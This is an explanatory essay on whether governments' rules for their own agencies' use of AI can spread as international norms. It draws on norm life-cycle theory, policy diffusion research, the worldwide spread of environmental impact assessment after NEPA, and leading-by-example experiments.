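# Can a government's own AI practices spread safety norms to other states?

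## What it means for a government's own use of AI to set an international norm

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge welfare claims, flag possible fraud, profile suspects and help doctors diagnose patients, and some governments have written rules for how their own agencies may do this. On 28 March 2024, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, announced such rules for the federal government. She told reporters that she and President Biden "intend that these domestic policies will serve as a model for global action" and that they would continue to call on "all nations to follow our lead" (White House, *Press Call by Vice President Harris on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

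Taken literally, that statement describes what two people intended. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), released the same day, made a stronger claim, describing the government as already "leading by example as a global model". Agencies had until 1 December to put the main safeguards in place, so that day foreign governments could read the policy but had little practice to observe.

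The claim to test is that other governments changed how they handle their own AI because the United States handled its AI in this way, and would not have done much the same anyway. Dates show who moved first, drafts and officials' recollections show who read what, and if the leader changes course, researchers can see whether the followers keep their practices. The United States did change course when the Trump administration later repealed the guidance, as Werner (2024) notes in an update to *White House Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Responsible AI Governance and Innovation*.

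### Rules for the state's own AI

Own-use rules are the rules a government sets for the AI that its own agencies buy, build or use. They differ from regulation of companies, such as a law that makes a developer test a product before selling it. Australia keeps the two separate. Its 2024 policy for agencies aimed to make the government "an exemplar" in the use of AI. Other measures covered the whole economy, including voluntary safety measures for industry and mandatory guardrails that were then only proposed. The December 2025 update, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), keeps the aim of being an exemplar. But a government that calls itself an exemplar does not necessarily have other countries in mind. The Australian policy is meant to meet the expectations of the Australian community, whereas Harris was addressing all nations.

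Rules for a government's own use of AI can also affect companies through procurement. Axios reported that companies wishing to sell AI to US agencies would have to meet specifications based on the new guidance, and a supplier that redesigns a product for one very large customer may well sell the new version to everyone else. The distinction between own-use rules and regulation still matters, because a government that regulates companies directs their behaviour, whereas under own-use rules it governs its own and can set an example in the ordinary sense.

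The safety practices at issue are fairly mundane steps to prevent harm from AI systems. Under the US policy, agencies had to assess, test and monitor any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Harris gave the example of a veterans' hospital, which would have to show that an AI diagnostic tool does not produce racially biased results before using it. Staff would check the tool's results, people harmed by a fraud detection system could seek a remedy, and air travellers could refuse facial recognition without losing their place in line. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a yearly list of its AI systems and their risks, which is one form of AI register. An agency that could not apply the safeguards had to stop using the system, unless its leadership could show that stopping would raise the overall risk or unacceptably disrupt critical operations.

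Governments have done damage by not taking such steps. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. Australia's government had to rescind 400,000 debts wrongly issued under "Robodebt", a scheme for detecting mistaken social security payments. In the Netherlands, the use of an algorithm pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty through wrongful demands to repay child benefits, and the government resigned over it.

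### What makes a standard a norm

Most research on how states come to share standards of conduct starts from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Here the actors are states. The word "appropriate" means that a norm carries a judgement about what a proper state ought to do, unlike a habit that many states happen to share. If every finance ministry bought the same spreadsheet program, that would not be a norm, because nobody would think worse of a ministry that bought another.

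Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in what people say about behaviour. People who break a norm feel a need to explain themselves, and people who keep it can expect approval or, where the norm is very old, no reaction at all. Their example is the United States, which kept using landmines in South Korea but also kept explaining why it had to. It would have had nothing to explain if it had not recognised a growing norm against them. They therefore measure the existence of a norm separately from compliance with it, because otherwise the claim that norms change behaviour would be true by definition.

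They also warn that political scientists tend to write of slavery or sovereignty as if each were a single norm, when each is a collection of norms whose mix has changed over time. "Responsible government use of AI" is also a collection. States might come to expect any decent government to have a public AI register while remaining indifferent to independent testing, and a researcher who asked only whether "the American model" had spread would miss this.

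### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a successful norm goes through three stages: emergence, rapid spread (which they call a cascade), and internalisation. Different people act in each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

Norms emerge because norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct, set out to persuade others. The rule that armies must treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral goes back to Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped to found what became the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink find it very difficult to explain such people's motives without empathy, altruism or commitment to an idea. Much of the persuasion consists of getting people to see something familiar in a new way. Dunant's circle, for example, had to convince commanders to stop regarding captured medical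 personnel as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, either a campaigning group or a standing body such as the World Bank, whose staff and purposes then shape the norm it promotes. Eventually they need support from states, because most norms have to become part of specific international rules or organisations before they can spread quickly, although women's suffrage spread without this step.

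Harris fits the role of norm entrepreneur reasonably well, though she was unusual in offering her own government's conduct as the argument. The motives fit less well. According to the White House's own summary, one aim of the executive order behind the US rules was to advance American leadership around the world, which differs from what motivated Dunant.

In the cascade, states that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and networks of campaigners take the lead in pressing the remaining states to adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialisation. It consists of diplomatic praise and censure, which material rewards and sanctions may reinforce. Governments give way for three related reasons. They want legitimacy, partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries say of them; they want to belong; and their leaders want others to think well of them.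 Domestic pressure, essential earlier, matters much less at this stage. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without any domestic pressure. The equivalent for AI would be a minister opening an AI register because all the other governments have one, without any demand from voters.

At the internalisation stage, people largely stop arguing about a norm, just as few now debate whether women should vote. Professions and bureaucracies train their members to follow it, largely through habit and repetition, until conforming is almost automatic and hardly needs a motive. For example, a procurement officer might ask for a system's test results as routinely as for an invoice. Such norms are powerful but hard to study because they leave no record of debate.

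The sequence is not inevitable. Many of the campaigners who worked against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned for temperance, but that norm never reached the second stage. A norm also may not need an entrepreneur. In *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of research on how policies spread, Gilardi (2012) describes a rival account of election monitoring by the political scientist Susan Hyde. In Hyde's account, the first governments to invite foreign observers did so to show that they were serious about democracy, and aid and investment followed. Once enough sincere governments had done this, refusing observers looked like an admission that a government was not serious about democracy, so governments with no democratic intentions began inviting them too. By 2006 observers attended more than 80 per cent of elections in countries without an established democracy. Others, among them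 Judith Kelley, give more credit to campaigning organisations and to figures such as the former US president Jimmy Carter. Hyde's account is more encouraging for Harris's claim, because in it the norm spreads through the conduct of states. But it is also a reason for caution about adopters, because some invited observers only to avoid suspicion.

### A third of the world's states

The tipping point comes between a norm's emergence and its cascade, when enough states have adopted the norm that others begin to join under international pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that this rarely happens before one third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage reached that threshold in 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848. Twenty states, about a third of those then in existence, had accepted it by then, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty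 years.

The landmine ban moved far faster. By May 1997 some 60 states supported it, again about a third, and in December of that year, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states joined the Ottawa treaty. (They write that the states "ratified" it. What happened in December was the signing, and ratifications came later.)

The United Nations has 193 members, so a norm for governments' own use of AI would need about 65 adopters, a third of the membership, before one could expect a cascade. That is more than three times the number that sufficed for suffrage. AI registers give a sense of how far off that is. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) searched country by country in June and July 2026 and identified national registers or similar inventories for 17 countries, which is 9 per cent of UN membership and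 48 states short of the threshold.

Whether a norm has reached its tipping point, however, depends on which states one counts and what one counts as adopting. A norm can be regional, or can belong to a group such as the liberal democracies. Das and Guha cite a survey of 36 governments by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, in which 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Three of the 36 had a mandatory repository of AI uses and another ten had a voluntary one. If both kinds count, adoption is 36 per cent, just past the tipping point for that group, but if only mandatory repositories count, it is 8 per cent.

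Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third rule a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. The rule also sets only a minimum, so a norm that reaches one third of states may still stall there.

Some states also matter more than others to a norm's success. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the purpose of the norm would fail without it. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them, but France and Britain both produced them, and their decision in mid-1997 to support the treaty may well have helped set off the cascade. Moral standing can have a similar effect. South Africa's support for the ban under Nelson Mandela influenced other states, particularly in Africa. A norm can also spread without unanimous support, as the landmine ban did even though the United States first supported it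 and then refused to sign the treaty.

A government that uses hardly any AI gives up little by adopting strict rules for its own use, so its adoption is weak evidence that the norm binds anyone. The critical states would be those whose agencies and armed forces use AI most heavily, but one of them doesn't necessarily have to go first. New Zealand, Australia and Finland led on women's suffrage, for example, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later.

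### Four routes from one government to another

Even a careful count of adopters does not show that any of them influenced another. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, use "diffusion" for cases in which other countries' earlier choices systematically affect a government's own decision. Evidence of diffusion has to overcome the default assumption that each government responded independently to its own circumstances, and that the results look alike because the circumstances were alike. Dozens of governments acquired similar software within a few years of one another and had similar trouble with it, so similar rules would be expected even without diffusion. Das and Guha make the same point about registers, whose similarities may reflect common administrative problems or a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

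Researchers usually group the ways in which one government's choice can affect another's under four headings: learning, emulation, competition and coercion.

Learning means that officials use another country's experience to estimate what a policy will do. In the textbook version, they start with a rough belief about the policy, watch its results abroad and revise that belief. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, may be an example. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies write in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that it has prompted public bodies in other jurisdictions to draw on it as a best practice. They worked on AI policy in the Canadian department that administers the directive, so they were well placed to know but were not impartial. By the time of their review, Canadian agencies had published only five of the impact assessments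 that the directive requires, so foreign officials could learn from how Canada had drafted its rule but had very little evidence of whether it worked.

Emulation occurs when officials copy a policy because respected states have it, regardless of its results. Gilardi places the norm life cycle under this heading. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, has an open licence, so any government can reuse it. A ministry would be emulating Canada if it adopted the tool because it respects Canada, without asking whether the tool had prevented any harm. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that governments around the world have adopted such assessments, and it finds similarities between Canada's tool and one from the Government of Dubai, both of which rely on self-assessment. Emulation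 would produce such similarities, but so would two governments separately looking for an inexpensive tool.

Competition can lead a government to match its rivals' practices even if it doesn't admire them, because it would otherwise lose something. In most of the research, that something is investment or trade. Tallberg and colleagues describe a similar risk with autonomous weapons. States with fewer rules might gain an edge in developing them, which tempts other states to loosen their own rules and can end in a race to the bottom. They do not report that this has happened. Competition can also lead to stricter rules. Gilardi recounts how California's strict emission standards forced car makers to build cleaner cars or lose the market, after which the makers had an interest in seeing the same standards elsewhere. A large government could use its purchasing power to influence AI suppliers in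 the same way.

Finally, coercion is pressure from powerful actors, usually through conditions attached to something the weaker party wants. Countries that wish to join the European Union must adopt its body of law, which now includes the AI Act, and the Act places duties on public authorities that use AI as well as on the firms that supply it. A candidate country will therefore adopt some rules on its own use of AI to qualify for membership, whatever it thinks of how European governments behave. Gilardi would rather not call this diffusion, since the influence is top-down, but he includes it because much of the literature does. He also notes that the method has worked less well since the 2004 enlargement, as complying became politically harder for governments such as those of Serbia and Turkey.

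A government's good example can spread a norm only through learning or emulation. If a state adopted a rule because of competition or coercion, the leader's own conduct may not have mattered. Simmons and colleagues suggest that learning should show up as adoption that follows measurable success elsewhere, competition as adoption among direct rivals, and coercion as adoption by states that depend on a power known to favour the policy. Emulation is harder to identify. Researchers have mostly measured it by the number of states that have already adopted a policy, but Gilardi points out that others have used the same figure to measure learning. Knowing that 65 states had adopted a norm would therefore not explain why the next one did.

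### Words, rules, practice and obligation

A government can follow another's lead in several senses, and it may do so in one sense but not the others. The least demanding is using the same words. Copied text can be excellent proof of influence. Gilardi gives the example of Venezuela, which copied Mexico's law on tax havens so closely that its version referred to the Mexican constitution and, because Mexico's list of suspect countries included Venezuela, blacklisted Venezuela itself. The copying makes the law's origin clear, but it doesn't show that Venezuelan officials had thought about tax havens. Shared vocabulary proves even less. Das and Guha warn that labels such as "AI register" or "use-case inventory" can refer to instruments with quite different legal status and purposes.

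A second level is a shared formal rule that binds agencies to do what the words describe. The three mandatory repositories in the OECD survey meet this test, but the ten voluntary ones do not.

A government's practice can fall short of its rules. Canada's mandatory rule had produced only five published assessments, and Bitar and colleagues attribute the low number to the rule's start date, the pandemic and possibly departments that had never heard of it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* describes an Australian trial of an AI impact assessment with the stated aim of making the government an exemplar. Agencies reported 43 assessments. Fourteen went beyond the initial screening, and none of those completed every step or obtained the legal review. The trial was voluntary and lasted only three months, so it would be unfair to call this a failure, but a foreign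 government that copied the assessment at that point would have adopted a process that no Australian agency had yet completed for a riskier system. Gilardi cites research that found a similar gap in labour rights, where trade with well-regulated partners changed the law on paper more than it changed how governments applied it.

At the most demanding level, governments follow the practice out of a sense of obligation. They believe a proper state must follow it, and they feel they have to explain themselves when they don't. If states generally follow a practice and also accept it as legally required, it becomes customary international law and binds them without a treaty. Tallberg and colleagues list this as one way global rules for AI might arise. A practice can be a norm without being seen as a legal requirement, but governments must still feel that they owe other governments an explanation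 for departing from it. The US policy required agencies to tell the public when they had waived a safeguard and why, but that was a duty to Americans under an American rule. It isn't evidence that the US government thought it owed other governments anything.

The four levels do not necessarily occur in order. An agency may test its systems carefully for years with no rule that requires it to. The United States, by repeatedly explaining why it kept its landmines in Korea, showed some sense of obligation towards a practice it had declined to adopt.

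## The case that a good example persuades other governments

Suppose a minister wants her country's agencies to assess AI systems before using them, and her colleagues object that this would bring the agencies to a halt. If another government has been doing it for five years, she can send officials to see how it has worked and use what they find to settle the dispute. Only actual practice can provide that evidence, though, and the American policy of March 2024 led to little practice at first.

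A rule published abroad also gives the minister's lawyers a text to work from. It already specifies which systems need an assessment, who signs it and when an agency may skip it. The rule helps in this way from the day it is published, even if it later turns out to work badly.

Campaigners, opposition politicians and judges can also use a foreign precedent to ask why their own country doesn't do the same, and their government then has to give a reason. This matters most before the tipping point, when a norm still depends on domestic pressure.

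If a government urges other states to test their AI when its own agencies do not, those states will probably point this out. Acting first removes that objection. A rule that burdens the leading government may also be a costly signal, an act that a state would be unlikely to take if its stated intention were false. The 2022 US pledge to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests may be an example.

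A good example only makes a rule easier to adopt and defend for governments that were already half willing. They don't have to admire the leader or make a sacrifice for the world's sake. This makes the argument plausible but hard to test, because half-willing governments are also the most likely to have acted anyway. The best historical evidence for it is an American environmental law of 1969.

### A law for federal agencies

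Congress wrote the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for federal agencies, whose projects many people saw as a significant source of pollution. The Act affected private companies mainly when they needed a federal permit or funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* reports that some observers trace the Act's central requirement to a Senate hearing in April 1969. Lynton Caldwell, a professor at Indiana University, testified that the policy needed an "action-forcing" element. Henry Jackson, who had introduced the Senate bill, agreed that without one they would have nothing but "lofty declarations". Congress settled on requiring a "detailed statement" of environmental effects, later known as the environmental impact statement, and President Nixon signed the Act on 1 January 1970.

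Other countries adopted the Act's domestic procedure for environmental impact assessment, though nobody seems to have planned for that. Yang (2019), in *The Emergence of the Environmental Impact Assessment Duty*, describes the requirement as something of an afterthought and cites doubts about whether Congress understood what it had passed. Other parts of the same section of the Act did have international aims, but Robinson (2009), in *NEPA at 40*, points out that agencies had made little use of them.

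An agency that proposes a law or a major action must first ask whether the proposal would significantly affect the environment. If the effects look minor, the agency writes a short assessment and stops. Otherwise it decides which effects and alternatives to study (scoping), gathers the information, and publishes a draft for comment. The finished statement has to cover the expected impact, the harm the agency could not avoid, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently use up.

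NEPA requires an agency to consider the damage a dam would do, but the agency may still build it. Congress gave no agency the power to enforce the Act, so enforcement was left to the courts, where citizens can sue to halt a project until the agency has followed the procedure.

Americans disagreed from the start about whether NEPA's impact statements were useful. Joseph Sax, a law professor who later came to support NEPA, predicted that it would produce little except material for law reviews and contracts for consultants. Oliver Houck, another law professor, complained of years of often irrelevant paperwork, but he thought the process was valuable because agencies had to gather information and listen to others before finishing a statement. Yang, who quotes both, adds that the greatest benefit may be the destructive projects that agencies withdrew or never proposed, which nobody can count.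 Foreign officials could see that a large government could follow such a procedure and still get things built, but they had no good measure of how much harm it prevented. The case therefore fits emulation at least as well as learning.

### From one country to 183 jurisdictions

France required impact assessments from 1977, China from 1979 and Brazil from 1981. In 1985 the European Economic Community told all its members to require them, and India followed in 1986, Mexico in 1988 and Russia in 1995.

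Counts of how many countries had adopted environmental review by the early 1990s differ. Sigal, in *Other nations follow US lead on NEPA*, put the number at about 80, along with some 35 American states. Robinson surveyed national legislation in 1992 and found only 39 countries with a requirement. The counts probably differ because Sigal included review processes "patterned after" NEPA, which need not be compulsory, while Robinson looked for legal requirements. The United Nations had about 180 members at the time, so the norm was well past Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark by Sigal's count but well short of it by Robinson's.

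Such laws spread quickly afterwards. A directory published in 1998 listed 108 countries with a legal duty, and by 2009 Robinson wrote of comparable laws in more than 160. Yang and two research fellows then reviewed 197 jurisdictions, including every UN member, and found a compulsory requirement in at least 183, or 93 per cent. Six definitely had none (Eritrea, Nauru, Singapore, Somalia, South Sudan and Suriname), and the status of the other eight was unclear.

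Yang accepts that some governments reached the same answer independently, which he calls convergence, but argues that deliberate copying played a large part. Aid agencies, the UN Environment Programme and academics ran programmes to help countries write environmental laws, and they most often promoted impact assessment. Yang's evidence comes partly from his own work on such programmes for the US government and a law school, and he concedes that there is little documentation because the training materials usually go unpublished.

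Ukraine shows how mixed the influences could be. *International Environmental Impact Assessment* (Teel 2001), a paper prepared with support from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes the Soviet system that Ukraine inherited. Expert committees already had to approve projects, and Soviet authorities added a separate review of environmental impacts in 1988. But public hearings rarely took place, even after Ukrainian law provided for citizens to take part. The American agency therefore helped to produce a western-style impact statement for an oil and gas field at Pasichna, with public hearings in September and December 1999. Officials and campaigners met the following March to discuss possible changes to the law. This is close to the minister's case, because officials could watch the procedure work on one of their own oil fields. But the United States had also sent experts and paid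 for the project, which goes well beyond setting an example.

Later adopters seem to have borrowed NEPA's idea more than its wording. NEPA's short text on assessment sets a general test of whether the effects would be significant, while the European directive and Uganda's 1995 statute rely mainly on lists of project types, such as dams and mines. Some countries went further than the United States. Kenya and Liberia, for example, require developers to get a licence based on the assessment before a project can go ahead.

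Many copies were also narrower than the original. Sigal found that assessment in most developing countries covered only large physical projects, such as dams and power plants, and usually did not cover policy decisions. Boling, in *Environmental Review and Decision Making*, likewise describes it as typically focused on particular sites. NEPA, by contrast, covers proposals for legislation, and American courts have applied it to whole government programmes. The gap has since narrowed. A European directive extended assessment to public plans and programmes in 2001, three decades after NEPA, and Yang sees the practice spreading elsewhere.

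For own-use rules, a more important difference is who has to obey. The European directive of 1985 applies to "certain public and private projects", so it covers a company building a refinery as well as a ministry building a road. Governments that copied NEPA often took a procedure that the United States had imposed on itself and imposed it on developers too, without necessarily following the American example of self-restraint. Yang also reached the figure of 183 by counting laws, generally without checking how well governments enforced them.

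### Assessment as a condition of money

Several of the institutions that spread impact assessment also lent money. By Sigal's account, most international lending agencies, including the World Bank, had built environmental assessment into their funding by the early 1990s. The World Bank requires an assessment for the projects it finances, regardless of the borrower's own law. Teel wrote that assessment laws had become a prerequisite for securing economic support. A government that wanted a loan for a dam therefore had a good reason to accept the procedure, even if it knew nothing about NEPA.

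The objection is serious, but it does not explain every case. France and the European Community did not need development loans when they acted. China passed its law in 1979, the year before the government in Beijing took over China's seat at the World Bank. Cuba and North Korea, which do not belong to the Bank, also have assessment laws. The condition also applies to individual projects, so a country could satisfy it without passing a general law, although having one presumably made dealing with lenders easier.

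The published counts cannot show whether poorer countries that legislated in the 1990s were influenced by the American example or by lenders' money. The two influences were linked, because the lenders were applying a procedure that began in Washington. Most likely, the American example persuaded some rich governments and international institutions, which then spread the practice further by paying for it or insisting on it. If so, the example was necessary for adoption to become so widespread, or at least sped it up, but would not have produced 183 adopters alone.

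### The pulp mills on the River Uruguay

In 2010 impact assessment gained some legal force between states. Uruguay had authorised the company Botnia to build a pulp mill at Fray Bentos, on the river it shares with Argentina, and Argentina sued Uruguay at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Both countries agreed that the project needed an impact assessment but disagreed about what it had to contain.

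In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that environmental impact assessment "has gained so much acceptance among States" that general international law may now require it where a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. Most lawyers read this as a finding of customary international law. Only eight years earlier, the legal scholar John Knox had suggested that any such duty was a myth.

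But the judges left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. They required only that it come before the project and that monitoring continue once operations begin. Argentina had argued that Uruguay must consult the people affected. The judges found no such duty in the agreements that Argentina relied on, though they found that Uruguay had consulted those people. According to the Court's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had broken its duty to co-operate with Argentina during the planning but not its duty to protect the river.

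A state can therefore meet the international obligation with an assessment much less detailed than an American impact statement. Only the general idea became international law, and only for harm that crosses borders. That took forty years, and the judges relied on what states in general were doing, not on what the United States had done first. An equivalent rule for AI would oblige governments to their neighbours to assess certain systems, but it would be a weak safeguard because each government could decide what went into its assessment.

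### When the United States cut back its own procedures

The United States has since weakened the procedure at home, which offers a test of whether other countries keep it without American leadership. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains the change. In 1977 President Carter directed the Council, a White House body created by NEPA, to write regulations binding on all federal agencies, and it issued them the following year. President Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. The Council concluded that without the order it might have no power to bind other agencies, and it removed the regulations by an interim rule that February. It received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made the removal final without changes on 8 January 2026.

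In May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to give agencies "substantial deference" over how they carry out NEPA, which makes it harder for citizens to challenge a poor assessment. The Council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett, announced the end of "NEPA's regulatory reign of terror", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump finalizes rollback of environmental rules blamed for crimping infrastructure* (2026).

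The Act still requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement for major actions with significant effects, but many agencies now follow their own procedures instead of common regulations. The United States has loosened its practice without abandoning it, so the change tests the commitment of the countries that followed its example less than repeal would have.

The practice seems to have continued abroad. Bradeen, Bookman and Chan (2026), in *Integrating climate considerations into environmental impact assessments*, studied 20 of the largest economies in Latin America and Asia and found governments revising their assessment rules and courts hearing disputes about them. They identified 57 cases about how particular projects had dealt with climate change, 43 of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. They also note that international courts have recently treated assessment as a core part of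 a state's duty to prevent serious environmental harm, including harm to the climate. The quality of assessments is uneven, and seven of the 20 countries required no assessment of climate effects.

Bradeen and colleagues give a worldwide total of more than 180 legal systems, but they take it from works published in 2019 and 2022, so it can't show whether any country has repealed its law since the American change. Yang found no sign of any repeal up to 2019. But a UN review, summarised by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2018), found that governments in some places were already weakening their procedures. If more do so now, the American retreat will not necessarily be the reason.

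Less than two years have passed since Trump revoked Carter's order, and environmental laws change slowly. Still, it makes sense that other countries have kept their assessment rules. Their agencies have staff who run assessments, consultants earn a living from them, and judges have their own precedents. When Madrid's city council split a ring road scheme into 15 projects, for example, the court ruled against the split under European law and did not need the American regulations. A country's example may matter a good deal while others are deciding whether to adopt a practice, but rather little once they have. NEPA had been in force for seven years when France acted and 55 years when Trump revoked the order. A government that repeals its rules within a year or two gives followers much less time to establish their own.

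### Leading by example in the laboratory

We can't observe what would have happened without NEPA, but economists can compare small groups with and without a leader in an experiment called a public-goods game. In one version, four players each start with 20 tokens, and each token put into a common account gives 0.4 tokens to every player. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so a purely selfish player never contributes. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone keeps theirs and 32 if everyone contributes all of them, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

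In the version with a leader, one player contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. The leader can't punish anyone, and the selfish incentives are the same as before. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2007) found that such leaders raised contributions, and raised them further if they could exclude members from the group. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data from 14 studies with 369 groups and confirmed that contributions were higher with a leader and that the effect lasted over repeated rounds.

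The leader gains less than the followers do. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, another analysis of many studies, found that followers give on average about 79 per cent of what the leader gives. At that rate, a leader who gave all 20 tokens in the game just described would end with about 27 and each follower with about 31. Everyone would still do better than if nobody had contributed, but Eichenseer found that few people want to lead.

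Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain the effect by assuming that some players will contribute if they expect enough others to. Once the leader has contributed, there is one fewer player who might not, so these players can tolerate a higher share of likely free riders among the rest. In their model, the tolerable share rises by the factor (N − 1)/(N − 2), where N is the size of the group. That is an increase of one half with four players, but only about half of one per cent with 193, the membership of the United Nations. In the model, leaders also have a stronger reason to contribute in larger groups, and contributions rose with group size in the data, but most of the studies used groups of three or four. States are also unequal, and one very large user of AI could matter far more to the others than one member in 193.

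States also differ in how much they would gain from a shared standard, and unequal gains seem to weaken the effect of an example. In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, Yu and Kocher (2020) had 236 people play ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Two members of each group earned 0.4 from every token in the common account, and the other two earned 0.8. Groups with an appointed leader of either type did not contribute significantly more than groups without one. Contributions did rise when members who earned 0.4 volunteered to lead, but the others exploited them, and they volunteered less as the game went on. Yu and Kocher suggest that people with different stakes disagree about what a fair contribution is. Governments that gain very different amounts from military AI, for example, might disagree in the same way.

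In a laboratory experiment, Gürerk and co-authors found that giving leaders the power to reward or punish raised contributions more than leading by example did, and that adding an example to those powers didn't raise contributions further. If governments behaved like these players, the World Bank's loan conditions would have done more than NEPA's example to spread environmental assessment among borrowers.

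There are good reasons not to apply these laboratory results directly to states. A follower in the laboratory knows exactly what the leader gave, and the leader can't take it back, but a foreign ministry may see only a published policy, which agencies may ignore and the next president may repeal. Ministries, legislatures and courts with different aims shape a government's decisions. No experimenter picks the leading state at random, so other states may suspect its motives. Contributing in the game is also a sacrifice. Giving up a weapon may be one too, but a country that carries out an impact assessment gets most of the benefit itself.

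## The case that power, markets and shared problems matter more than example

Even Yang accepts that some countries developed impact assessment independently. Sceptics think this is common, and that when one country does influence another, its market or its money usually matters more than its conduct. If they are right, a government that wants foreign agencies to test their AI should spend less effort on setting an example and more on drafting international templates or changing what its suppliers build.

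### Separate answers and shared templates

Governments can adopt similar policies because they face the same problem, not because they are copying one another. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare governments that respond alike to tax evasion, air pollution or an ageing population to people who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. For AI, the shared problem would be failures at home such as Robodebt and the Dutch child benefit scandal.

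A steady run of adoptions across countries does not prove that governments are learning from one another. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) models governments that choose a policy without knowing how well it will work and may find out before they choose again. It compares governments that learn only from their own experience with governments that learn from one another's experiments. The results are similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. This might happen because most governments that try a policy that works will keep it, while most that try one that fails will drop it, so the successful policy becomes more common even if no government learns from another.

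Governments can also resemble one another because they worked from the same document. Experts from several countries may work out a policy together, or an international organisation may bind its members to one by law. The organisation may instead recommend a model, review members' progress and rank them, which puts pressure on governments that depart from the model to justify themselves. A ministry might open an AI register to improve its ranking, without knowing or caring which country opened the first one.

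Environmental policy offers good evidence that shared institutions have this effect. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, compared 40 environmental measures in 24 industrialised countries between 1970 and 2000. The countries' policies grew much more alike, mainly because of binding international rules and, to a considerable degree, because of communication between governments. Competition for business did not seem to play a role. But the study measures communication by countries' shared membership of international institutions, so it cannot show whether officials who met there copied each other or all copied the institution's recommended model.

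The influence of example can be closely tied to international discussions. National limits on the heavy metals that factories discharge into surface water became stricter and more alike, even though no binding international standard existed. Hungary copied Germany's limits, but Holzinger and colleagues trace such borrowing largely to discussions within the EU about a common approach to water policy.

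Templates also tend to start as one state's policy. Holzinger and Knill observe that international promotion of a policy often begins with a state that already has it and would rather see others adopt it than adjust to someone else's. The World Bank's assessment procedure, for example, began in Washington. An early adopter can therefore have a great deal of influence through a template. It needs a written rule and diplomats to promote it, but its own agencies need not have followed the rule very well.

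### Rules that spread with products

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) apply the idea to the draft of the EU's AI Act. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that do not require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

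The de facto effect depends on two decisions. A company that sells software for managing workers, say, must decide whether the European market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it must decide whether to build a second version, without the European safeguards, for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung identify five conditions that favour a single compliant version:

- The market is large, and multinational firms serve it.
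- The EU's rules are stricter than those elsewhere, at least in some respects.
- Regulators have the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish violations.
- Customers and suppliers do not leave when compliance raises the price or lowers the quality.
- Two versions cost more than one, for instance because a requirement affects the design at an early stage.

This does not depend on admiration for Europe. The company's customers in Brazil would get the safeguards even if Brazil's government had never heard of the AI Act and European ministries used AI recklessly themselves.

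Own-use rules have much less of this force, because many of them don't require any change to a product. An agency's officials may have to hear appeals from people whose benefits an algorithm has stopped, or list the algorithm in a register, but a foreign agency that buys the same software doesn't take on those duties. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for "various government applications", whose markets tend to be regional. They gave the proposed ban on police use of real-time facial recognition only a small chance of affecting products outside Europe, and thought any such effect would come from shaping norms, as those who believe in the power of example would expect. These were forecasts about a draft law, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its details.

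Chinese data protection law shows that a state can borrow another's rules for companies without accepting similar limits on itself. In 2021 China adopted a law that protects citizens against private companies much as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the law gives citizens no protection against the state's own use of their data.

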